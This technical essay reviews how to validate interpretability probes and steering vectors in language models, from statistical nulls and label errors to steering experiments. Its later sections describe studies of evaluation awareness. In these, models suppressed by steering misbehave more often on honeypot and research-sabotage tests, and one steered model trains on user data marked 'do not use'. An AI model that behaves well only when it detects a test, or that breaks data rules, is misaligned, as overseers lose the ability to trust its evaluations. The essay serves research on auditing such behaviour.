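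Sometimes these choices leave several explanations that fit equally well. Statisticians call such a problem *non-identifiable*, and more data of the same kind does not solve it. In the paper's minimal example, an input X, which is 0 or 1, is copied to two internal nodes, A and B, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node leaves the output correct, so the other appears to explain the behaviour by itself. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. A better test is to force one node to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1 whichever node the researcher forces, and only an explanation that includes both nodes predicts this.

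Probes have a similar problem. Subhnil and colleagues compared failed reasoning attempts that one step had made unrecoverable with failed attempts that could still have succeeded. One probe gave the unrecoverable attempt the higher score in 76% of random pairs, but another probe, trained differently on the same activations, did so in only 40%. Neither ordering can therefore be taken as the model's own ranking of the attempts. Steering doesn't settle this by itself, since *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour.

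For probes, *The Dead Salmons* recommends restricting the allowed explanations, for example to simple classifiers. For causal methods, it recommends more varied interventions. If several explanations still fit, researchers should report all of them. The paper argues that even if a network implements one particular algorithm, the evidence still has to single that algorithm out. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, but a direction cited in a safety case is no longer exploratory.

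### A positive control that read below the null

A *positive control* is a case where the effect is known to be present. It tests whether the probe or direction misses real effects, whereas the checks so far guard against false positives. In the opening example, the team could write prompts that look like ordinary messages but state outright that they are tests. If the probe scored these as ordinary, a low score elsewhere could not show that the model had failed to recognise a test.

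Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six measurement failures from a research programme on refusal and moral judgement. Several depend on how many dimensions the activations effectively use, which he measures with the *participation ratio*:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the activations along a set of perpendicular directions. If four directions have a variance of 1 each, PR = 4²/4 = 4. If the variances are 97, 1, 1 and 1, PR = 100²/9412, or about 1.06, because almost all the variance is along one direction.

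Reblitz-Richardson tested whether certain directions lay within a three-dimensional subspace for moral content in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by measuring the fraction of each direction's length that falls inside the subspace. As a positive control, he left out each known moral direction in turn and measured it against the subspace. These directions should have scored high, but at the token where the model decides whether to refuse, they scored only 0.40 to 0.47. This was below the null of 0.557, the 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance as the activations.

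This was because the activations at that token use few dimensions, with a participation ratio of 14.7. In a space of n equal dimensions, a random direction typically has about √(k/n) of its length inside a k-dimensional subspace. For a three-dimensional subspace here, that is √(3/14.7), or 0.45. With a thousand dimensions it would be only 0.05, and a reading of 0.45 would stand out. Known moral content read below the null at this token, so a low reading for a refusal direction could not show that the direction was unrelated to moral content.

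Reblitz-Richardson recommends moving to another token or comparing two directions by cosine similarity. But a low participation ratio is only a warning. In GPT-OSS-20B it was also low at the decision token, but the positive control scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, so the measure still worked.

The null can fail when a few dimensions dominate. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension holds 59% of the variance. Random directions drawn to match the covariance nearly all point along it, so they resemble each other and most things measured against them. The null for the subspace measure rose to 0.92 out of a maximum of 1, so hardly any real direction could have exceeded it. Rescaling every dimension to equal variance raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 and usually repairs the null. In one case, though, rescaling put the refusal direction above its controls (0.20 against 0.10), while removing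 the dominant dimensions put it below them (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment of the null can fix such a measurement, and that the researcher should change the position or the prompt format.

Another failure involved attribution, which divides an effect among a model's components. The parts should sum to the whole effect, but for OLMo-3 they summed to 3.05 times that. The model rescales each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the calculation left that step out. The program's check only required a total of at least 0.90, so the error passed. Including the rescaling brought the total to 0.9999, and the check now also rejects totals above 1.10.

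This evidence comes from one research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models. The collection includes only failures that someone caught. A later rereading, not the calibration procedure, caught one error that had reached a published paper. The arithmetic behind the first two failures applies to any model with such activations, but nobody knows how common these failures are elsewhere.

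### Refitting on new samples and seeds

A direction can classify well even when it still depends heavily on which examples were used to compute it. With eight stories for each side of a concept, Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors reached a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. Yet two vectors computed from different sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, which puts them more than 60 degrees apart. Two teams could therefore each validate a vector for the same concept and then steer in substantially different directions.

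| Stories per side | Median AUROC | Cosine between independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | Not given | 0.994–0.995 |

A simple model accounts for most of this. Suppose each vector is the true difference of means plus random error whose squared length is inversely proportional to the number of stories, N. The expected cosine is then roughly N/(N + k), where k measures how noisy the concept is. Setting k = 11 gives 0.42 for 8 stories and 0.92 for 128, close to what Scherbakov and colleagues found. For 500 stories it gives 0.98, slightly lower than they found. A team can estimate k from two small samples and work out how many examples it needs.

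*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that about 150 pairs are enough to compute a steering vector for most of its 36 datasets, because the result has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector computed from 500 pairs. However, the smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, so vectors from independent samples would agree less.

Seeds, which fix the random choices made in training, matter mainly for complex probes. A difference of means has no seed, and regularised logistic regression has a single best solution. Kramár and colleagues found large differences between seeds, particularly for nonlinear probes, and used these differences to select better probes. This is reasonable if the final score comes from data not used for the selection.

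Analysts also need to record how they computed the direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas note that a linear classifier's weights also cancel noise, so they generally don't point along the difference between the class means. A score for the weight vector therefore doesn't validate the difference in means, or vice versa. Agreement between refits doesn't show that a direction is correct either, because a consistent labelling mistake reappears in every refit.

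### Labels as the reference standard

A probe's score measures agreement with its labels, so the labels act as the reference standard. Labelling errors made by people or another model carry into later analyses that use the probe, just as a standard weight's uncertainty carries into the scales calibrated with it.

Random errors are fairly harmless. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the expected shift in AUROC when e of N labels are wrong at random and the two classes are equal in size:

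shift ≈ (e/N) × |2A − 1|

where A is the true AUROC. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.97 will measure about 0.97 − 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.923. For a difference of means, swapping 10% of the pairs at random shortens the vector to about 80% of its proper length but leaves its expected direction unchanged. A later steering experiment would then use a weaker push than its α suggests.

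Systematic errors are worse because a probe can learn them. By the same formula, a perfect probe should score only 0.95 against labels with 5% random errors, so a score of 0.97 would suggest that the probe had learned to reproduce some of the mistakes. For instance, if the labellers treated every multiple-choice prompt as a test, the direction would shift towards representing multiple-choice format, and this would raise the measured score.

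Label error rates can be high and are hard to measure. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgements about which of two replies is better. A checking model found errors in 18.4% of randomly chosen test pairs. Across the audit it confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three checking models agreed on only 118, and all three on 38.

A stable AUROC doesn't show that the labels are sound. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) describes two automatic labellers that marked 25.9% and 54.6% of the same set of answers correct, but the AUROC under test moved only from 0.571 to 0.599.

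Teams often check a model's labels against human ones. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, for example, reports 93% agreement between humans and the model that sorted its reasoning traces. High agreement doesn't establish that the labels are accurate, since the humans may be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for known human error rates, assuming that human and model errors are independent within any given kind of case. The correction fails if both mistake benchmark formatting for a test.

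Researchers cannot yet write reliable labels for some concepts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that one such concept is strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may just be reacting to the name. A model told to play a liar may be following instructions, and a misleading prompt may change what a model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. Smith and colleagues consider model organisms promising but expect them to raise the same doubts about belief and motive. Until better labels exist, a team can at least report what it observed, such as "gave a false answer after an instruction to deceive", and treat the inference from that behavior to deception as a separate link in the chain.

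### A minimal validation record

A record for a direction should let another team recompute the vector and see which explanations for its score have not been ruled out. The necessary checks depend on the claim. For example, a direction used only as a detector doesn't need to beat a random network, but any claim of absence needs a positive control. The last column shows how little of this the probe in the opening example has.

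| Entry | What to record | Opening example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Model version, layer, token position, method of calculation, and the vector itself | Weights of a linear probe |
| Claim | The two groups it separates | Test-like and ordinary prompts |
| Labels | Who or what assigned them, what they observed, estimated error rate | The team's own; error rate unknown |
| Held-out score | Value and uncertainty, how the data were split, number of probes tried | AUROC 0.97 on fresh prompts from the same collection |
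| Different data | What changed, and the score after each change | None |
| Nulls and baselines | Score and spread for shuffled labels, control task, random networks and text-only classifiers | None |
| Positive control | The known case, its reading, and the smallest effect the test could find | None |
| Stability | Cosine between vectors from independent samples; spread across seeds if relevant | None |
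| Open alternatives | Explanations that no check has ruled out | Layout, length, template, labelling habits |

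## From a validated probe to a steering claim

A validation record covers how well a direction sorts examples. Developers who steer with that direction, as some now do in audits before release, need to know how the model's output changes when they push its activations in that direction. A good score isn't enough to predict this, because training a probe uses only activations and labels, while the effect of steering depends on later layers.

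### The geometry of probing and steering

Suppose two groups of activations have means μ₁ and μ₀ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely activations vary within a group and in which directions. Fisher's discriminant, the standard linear classifier for this case, has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The inverse covariance gives the most weight to directions in which the groups differ widely relative to their spread. If each group follows a normal distribution, no other score has a higher AUROC.

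For steering, let s be a score for some behaviour, such as the log-odds of a refusal. Adding αv to the activation changes s by approximately

Δs ≈ α ∇s · v

The gradient ∇s lists how fast s rises with each number in the activation. It depends on the later layers and on the current prompt, and it doesn't appear in the formula for w. The approximation holds only for small changes to the activation.

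For example, suppose activations have two components, x and y, which vary independently. The group means differ by 1 in both, but the standard deviation within a group is 0.25 for x and 2 for y. The variances are 1/16 and 4, so w = (16, 0.25), and the probe relies almost entirely on x. Suppose also that the later layers use only y, so ∇s = (0, 1).

| Direction, scaled to length 1 | AUROC | Change in s for a push of length 1 |
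|---|---|---|
| Probe weights (1.00, 0.016) | 0.998 | 0.016 |
| Difference of means (0.71, 0.71) | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The worse classifier steers about 45 times as strongly. Removing the probe's direction fails in the same way, because it deletes x and leaves y almost untouched. The behaviour would stay the same even though y carries information about the concept and drives the output. The team in the opening example subtracted a probe's weights, which could explain why the refusal rate did not change.

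If ∇s were (1, 0), the probe weights would steer better, and if it were (1, −1), the difference of means would have no effect. There is still some reason to prefer the difference of means for steering, because it is how the activations differ between the groups, whereas the weights also compensate for noise. Multiplying the weights by the variances undoes that compensation and recovers the difference of means, (16 × 1/16, 0.25 × 4) = (1, 1).

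*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared a continuous range of directions between these two, setting each direction's strength so that they all disturbed unrelated text equally. Steering worked best nearer the difference of means. For sentiment, a direction partway along had a 27–56% stronger effect than the difference of means, but this gain shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used matching texts. The comparison used directions calculated by formula, so it doesn't directly cover probes trained in other ways.

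Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the first-order effect into three factors. They measured how much a push v changes the total probability of tokens that express a concept:

Δp ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Here J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the output scores, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. The first factor, *capacity*, is how much the output changes in response to the push. The second, *responsiveness*, is close to zero if the concept's tokens are almost impossible or almost certain in the context. The third, *alignment*, is whether the change favours those tokens over others.

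Across 50 concepts and four model families, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept. Of several thousand directions, the output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 effective ones, depending on the model, and these changed with the context. A steering result therefore applies primarily to prompts like those tested. Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to the sensitive directions. Steering improved by 17–118%, while concept detection worsened by 3%. A team that always keeps the candidate with the highest AUROC may therefore discard a much better steering vector.

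### The capitulation study

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) compared the probe scores of directions with the effects of removing those directions. It studied *capitulation*, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered trivia questions from a pool of 568. The user then pushed back with simple doubt, an appeal to authority, distress, or an appeal to what other people think. Each type of pushback had five wordings. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data.

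For each question on which the model sometimes gave way and sometimes held firm, they took the average activation when it gave way and subtracted the average when it held firm. They then averaged these differences over the questions to get the direction. Comparing activations within each question prevents the direction from simply separating hard questions from easy ones. A direction passed if its AUROC on held-out questions reached 0.70 and exceeded a shuffled-label null by two standard deviations.

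As a positive control, the same procedure had to separate conversations with pushback from those without, and it scored 1.000 in every model. This shows that the code works, but pushback is obvious in the text, so the score doesn't show that the procedure could find a faint signal.

For three of the models, the researchers removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer and measured how often each model reversed a correct answer on questions set aside for this test.

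| Model | AUROC | Passed | Change in reversals, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.678 | No | Not tested |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | No | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen 3B | 0.617 | No | Not tested |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | Yes | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen 14B | 0.720 | Yes | Deferred |
| Llama 1B | 0.569 | No | Not tested |
| Llama 3B | 0.655 | No | Not tested |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | Yes | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

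In Qwen 7B, reversals fell from 17.8% to 13.0% of initially correct answers, a reduction of about a quarter. Neither of the other removals had a detectable effect. The plan also required a test on Qwen 14B, but the researchers deferred it because of a spending limit they had set in advance.

These rates depend on another instrument, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that classified each reply by its final answer. One of the two researchers relabelled 200 replies without seeing Claude's labels and agreed with 162 of them (81%). Chance-corrected agreement was 0.707, just above the preset minimum of 0.70. All 200 replies came from Qwen 1.5B and Llama 1B, so this check doesn't cover the model in which the effect appeared.

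In the most common disagreement, with 14 cases, the judge marked a reply incorrect that the researcher read as correct. Such errors inflate the reversal rate. If they are equally common with and without the direction, they shrink the measured difference rather than create one. But removing a direction may change how a model words its answers, which could change the judge's error rate. A validation sample of Qwen 7B replies from both conditions would show whether it does. Running a model at lower arithmetic precision changed about one label in ten, so the researchers used full precision throughout.

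### Whether probe quality predicts the effect

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality, not statistical significance, predicts causal relevance. Their warning about significance is useful, because the direction in Qwen 1.5B clearly beat its shuffled-label threshold (0.632 against 0.580) but removing it had no detectable effect. Their claim about probe quality has much weaker support.

The three directions come from three models that also differ in size, training and how readily they capitulate. Any of these differences could explain the results. If probe quality were irrelevant, the best of three probes would still have the largest effect one time in three. The other two probes are in the wrong order, since removing the 0.632 direction reduced reversals slightly and removing the 0.710 direction increased them slightly.

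The interval for Qwen 1.5B also includes −4.8, the effect measured in Qwen 7B. From the published intervals, the two effects differ by 2.7 points with a standard error of about 2.7, so the experiment can't distinguish them. The difference from Llama 8B is clearer, at 6.2 points with a standard error of about 2.5, but the probe scores for that pair are hard to distinguish. They are based on 75 and 84 questions with four pushbacks each, which gives each AUROC a standard error of nearly 0.03 even if all the replies are independent. That makes the gap between 0.778 and 0.710 less than two standard errors of the difference. So the only two models with clearly different effects may have equally good probes.

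In the Llama 8B test, 13% of replies in both conditions also fell into repetition loops. For all eight models, each type of pushback was used only once per question, so every comparison of giving way with holding firm also compares two types of pushback. A later check that wasn't part of the original plan suggested that the directions don't mainly track the type of pushback.

A better test would keep the model fixed and vary the quality of the direction. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) did something similar with speech recognition in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*. They steered at different layers and compared each layer's probe accuracy with the largest reduction in word errors from steering there. The rank correlation was 0.64 and 0.51 in two settings, but 0.00 and −0.29 in two others. Probe accuracy can thus help choose where to steer in some models and be useless in others.

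Other measures may better predict whether steering works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering works better when the differences within individual training pairs agree with the final vector. A team can calculate this agreement from activations it already has. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) looks at whether the model's output layer can read the concept at the steering layer, and predicts that steering will probably fail if only a more complex decoder can. But *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found the opposite pattern, in which steering works although the output layer reads nothing useful. These measures can help a team decide what to try first, but the team still has to run the steering experiment.

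### Decodable errors that steering did not correct

If a model's activations show that it is making a mistake, steering might correct the mistake. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested this on medical exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The target was an error Liu calls overthinking, in which the model usually answers a question correctly when sampled repeatedly but gets it wrong in a particular long answer.

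A probe separated these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, only somewhat better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class, and its AUROC was 0.672. Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed steering, and none reliably improved accuracy. In the main result, on 1,273 questions, accuracy changed by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.8 to +2.4. The vectors did affect the output, since between 38% and 56% of answers changed in three conditions that Liu examined closely. A refusal direction worked in the same code, so broken software doesn't explain the null result.

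The probe would have failed Aamir and Bin Adil's 0.70 threshold, but a stronger probe in the same study was no more useful for steering. It distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy, yet steering with the corresponding direction gained 1.5 points, which is within chance. Liu attributes this to overlap between the direction and computation the model needs. Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions made almost no difference on average.

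Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, had a much better probe. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle in which a program can check, after every step, whether the target number is still reachable. By the end of a written solution, probes predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. They steered with probe weights, differences of means, and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. In the main tests on attention heads, the two settings that corrected the most answers each corrected 5 of 256, but they also made 3 and 4 correct answers wrong, respectively.

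A high AUROC evidently doesn't guarantee that steering will work, though the 0.94 was measured at the end of the solution, when there is little left to steer. The signal may also result from steps the model has already got right, in which case adding it to the activations wouldn't supply a missing step. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise tried seven ways of choosing a direction for correctness in small evaluations, and the outputs changed, but not as intended. All of these results come from models much smaller than those at the current frontier.

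Steering along some correctness directions does affect accuracy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that accuracy on 617 held-out questions differed by 9.1 points between the strongest negative and positive settings. Steering along a random direction or an orthogonal one changed accuracy by less than a point. This shows that the correctness direction influences answers, but comparing the two extremes doesn't show how much steering improves on the unsteered model.

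A failed steering test does not undo a probe's validation as a detector. Liu used a probe for correctness to decide when the model should decline to answer. When the model answered only the 60% of questions that the probe rated most reliable, its accuracy was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

### Effects that do not match the label

The reverse inference, from a vector's steering effect to what it represents, can also fail. A vector that makes a model more honest on a benchmark may not represent honesty. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) gives an example. Its main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to say whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Without steering, the model never answered "contradiction". A steering vector raised its accuracy on the contradiction problems from 0 to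 100%, which could be mistaken for a repair of the model's reasoning.

They then applied the vector to problems the model already solved 99.6% of the time, where the right answer was always "entailment". Accuracy fell to 40.4%, because the model now called 298 of 500 cases contradictions. The vector made the model produce a particular word, since adding a constant to the label's output score reproduced the vector's results. Steering only at the final answer token gave the full gain, while steering during the written reasoning gave none.

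*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) examines plus and minus sign errors in five models' mathematics. Subtracting a "minus" direction from Llama-3.3-70B flipped 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in calculus problems. Random directions of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 across the whole experiment, so the effect was highly specific to the chosen direction. But on determinants, the same intervention broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction represents a minus sign, whether or not the sign is right. Comparing it with random directions could not have revealed this without also testing the intervention on correct answers. In Phi-4, the same analysis placed the sign decision just as clearly in the late layers, but the intervention flipped only 10 of 281 wrong minus signs across both tasks.

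A probe reading taken after steering isn't enough either. After steering in one of Bourrel and colleagues' speech models, the next layer's probe classified 99.87% of recordings from male speakers as female, up from 8.09%. The word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. In the opening example, a changed probe score wouldn't have filled the gap, because subtracting a probe's own direction almost certainly changes that probe's score. Better checks would be to train a new probe on the altered activations and to see whether the model still behaves as if it recognises a test.

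### SteerCheck and its three null families

Comparisons with other vectors can show that an effect is specific only if they are fair. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, object to the usual practice of giving control vectors the same length as the vector being tested. In the two-number example, the probe direction hardly affects the output, so a vector of the same length along y would seem to have a specific effect only because it disturbs the model more.

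They match vectors by their effect on unrelated text instead. For each vector, they adjust the strength c until the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts have changed by a fixed amount κ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For small pushes,

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. Solving for c and putting it into the steering formula gives

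Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (∇s · v) / √(vᵀFv)

If the output is four times as sensitive to one vector as to another, measured by vᵀFv, the first vector gets half the strength. The comparison then reflects how well each vector lines up with the behaviour, relative to how much it disturbs everything else. The disturbance is matched only for the chosen neutral prompts and text length, so it may still differ on the task.

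The main test used Qwen3-14B and a difference-of-means vector meant to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Luo and colleagues compared the vector's average effect on 128 items with the effects of three families of 320 control vectors. *Isotropic* vectors point in completely random directions. *PCA* vectors are random mixtures of the eight directions in which the activations vary most. *Sign-randomised* vectors come from the same pairs of texts as the original vector, but each pair's difference gets a random sign before averaging.

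| Family | Controls with a larger effect than the original | Adjusted p-value | Controls with a cosine above 0.5 to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| PCA | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The preset threshold was 0.01, so the original vector passed against the first two families and failed against the third. A quarter of the vectors made with random signs still pointed in substantially the same direction as the original, so randomizing the signs did not always remove what the pairs have in common.

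For example, suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference has length 1, with 0.6 of it along the original vector and 0.8 in some unrelated direction. With random signs, the differences mostly cancel, leaving typical totals of 0.6 × √100 = 6 along the original and 0.8 × √100 = 8 in unrelated directions. The sum has length √(6² + 8²) = 10, so its cosine with the original is typically 0.6 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. With 10,000 pairs, the totals are 60, 80 and 100, so the cosine is the same, and collecting more data doesn't make these controls less like the original.

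Luo and colleagues use A for the corresponding quantity, the typical share of a pair's difference that lies along the average direction. In their main test, A was 0.61 and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all with models from the Qwen family, the standard deviation was at least 0.44.

The p-value can still be valid. It estimates how often random signs would do at least as well if it made no difference which text in a pair counted as the positive one. That requires the two texts to be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, but it doesn't require the controls to be unrelated to the original. All four controls that beat the original had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. Their success shows that close copies of the vector also work, which isn't evidence against the original. The test would have passed with two such draws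 instead of four. A failure here means that the study didn't show, at the 1% level, that the correct signs work better than random ones. It isn't evidence that unrelated directions would work as well. A team should publish the cosines so that readers can see whether the controls that beat the original were close copies of it.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for steering with differences of means. The average gain across 109 settings was 0.124, while three kinds of control, including vectors from shuffled labels and vectors matched by KL divergence, averaged close to zero. However, individual controls could still have had strong effects, because those pointing along the original vector and those pointing against it would cancel in the average. Each comparison also had only 20 control vectors.

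### How much of the effect belongs to the vector

Luo and colleagues also sorted all 960 control vectors by their cosine similarity to the original. Vectors with a cosine near 0 had 29% of the original's effect on average, so part of the effect comes from almost any disturbance of this size. Vectors at 0.30, an angle of more than 70 degrees, had 73% of the effect, and those at 0.69 had 91%. Vectors pointing the opposite way, with a cosine of about −0.88, had an opposite effect 80% as large. The effect depends on direction, but a wide range of directions produces most of it. Outperforming random vectors therefore doesn't show that the original is the model's own representation of anything.

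This matters for directions estimated from small samples. Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors from two sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. If the same pattern held for their concepts, either vector could produce most of the other's effect, so successful steering would be weak evidence that either was an accurate estimate. However, Luo and colleagues found the pattern after their main analysis, for one behaviour at one layer of one model.

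Their most informative test of meaning used pairs of prompts rather than random vectors. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong about the fact and one in which the user is right. A vector that reduces sycophancy should improve the score on the first prompt without changing it on the second. In two models, each scored in two ways, steering always improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four cases it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like a general tendency to contradict people than a reduction in sycophancy.

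The result also depended on the scoring method. Qwen3-14B passed on one of the automatic scores, but human raters found no clear improvement in its free-form answers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed on both automatic scores but passed with the human raters. A steering claim should therefore specify the score it is based on.

### What a steering claim needs and what it can inherit

A claim that steering with a direction changes a behaviour needs its own evidence:

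1. The effect appears on held-out prompts, grows over a stated range of strengths, and reverses when the vector is reversed. For removal, where there is no reverse, the team compares removal of other directions.
2. The effect exceeds that of several families of control vectors matched for their disturbance of unrelated text, with the cosines reported.
3. Cases that the label implies should stay the same do stay the same, such as answers that were already correct or users who were already right.
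4. Something other than the original probe shows that the intervention changed the concept.
5. The judge or score is accurate on steered outputs as well as ordinary ones.

A claim that steering has no effect needs the fourth and fifth of these, plus a positive control and a stated detection limit, as any claim of absence does. Liu's refusal direction is a partial positive control, because it shows that the code can change behaviour but not that it could have corrected a medical answer. Some models can also detect that they are being steered, which complicates any claim about how they would behave otherwise.

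The steering claim can reuse the probe's definition of the direction, the record of where the labels came from, and the measured stability of the vector, but only if the team steers with exactly the vector it validated. It also inherits every alternative explanation that the probe's validation left unresolved. For example, if the probe may be detecting the layout of test prompts, steering with it may be changing the model's response to layout. The AUROC is evidence that the direction separates the two groups, but not that steering has an effect or how large that effect is.

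Probing evidence may also carry over to a new model better than steering evidence does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used linear maps to transfer directions between three models. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 pairings, the transferred steering vector kept a smaller share of its effect than the probe did, although nine of the pairings were inconclusive by the study's criteria. A team that moves to a new model should expect to repeat the steering tests even if the probe still works.

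## From steering results to an audit finding

A steering experiment measures what a model does while someone alters its activations. An audit finding describes the model as it runs unaltered, so the step from one to the other needs its own evidence. Developers already take this step in *system cards*, the reports they publish on a new model's capabilities and safety tests. They usually want to know whether the model behaves well in tests only because it recognises that it is being tested. If so, suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse.

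### Fourteen vectors for one concept

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes such an experiment with 100 *honeypot* prompts, which give the model an apparently unwatched chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time its responses included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. An earlier model, Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts.

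The team then picked 14 vectors that it suspected of representing or supporting evaluation awareness.

| Source | Labels | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features that became more active on misalignment tests during training | Fake or suspicious content; AI safety and rationalism; text written by machines; fictional entities | Same for all |
| Other autoencoder features, found by ad hoc methods such as looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test | Life inside a dream or simulation; tests or lessons sent by God or fate; illusions and imagination; three overlapping labels for the surreal, the fictional and the hypothetical | Same for all |
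| Difference between the activations on the last token of two short prompts | Fictional vs. real scenario; hypothetical vs. current situation; testing vs. conversation; testing vs. null | Varies |

Only three of the labels mention tests, and most of the others concern fiction or fakery. Including these is reasonable because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may treat it much like a test, but it means the experiment covers a family of related concepts. Each vector in the last row depends on the wording of a single pair of prompts. Recomputing it from several paraphrases would show how much the wording matters.

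In each run, the team steered against one vector at every token. It chose the strengths by trial, looking for the largest visible effect that didn't garble the output, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as nonsense. Anthropic says that more systematic methods for setting the strength and detecting damage would increase confidence in the results. Choosing strengths by their effect makes sense when searching for hidden misbehaviour, but the resulting figures are closer to maximum effects than typical ones.

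### What suppression changed

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | One or a few of 50 | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors made the model mention a test less often. Most either left the misbehaviour rate at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%, and the strongest raised it to 8–9%.

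The team also steered the model during 50 automated audits, in which another model spent several turns trying to draw out bad behaviour. Two vectors, "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional vs. real scenario", each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The steered model followed harmful instructions more often, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one audit, it trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use" while writing that this broke the rules.

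A snapshot of the model saved earlier in training was more sensitive to steering. Almost every vector stopped it from mentioning tests at all, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that some of the improvement during training came from evaluation awareness and some did not.

Steering only shows what an outside edit can do, so the team also collected 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the first four features in the table predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but explained only a small share of the variation. This is evidence that the features have some part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

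Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. This need not involve strategic deception, it adds, because noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles. It also takes the small size of the effects as a positive sign that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned". The conclusion about alignment is weaker, because it assumes that steering removed most of the model's recognition that it was being tested. The evidence for that assumption is that the model mentioned tests less often, but a model can stop mentioning a test while still recognising it. Anthropic suggests that some of the features may relate more to mentioning tests than to recognising them.

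Other models provide even less evidence. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models on similar scenarios and found that most of them almost never mentioned a test, so spoken awareness can't show whether suppression worked in those models.

### What ten random features can rule out

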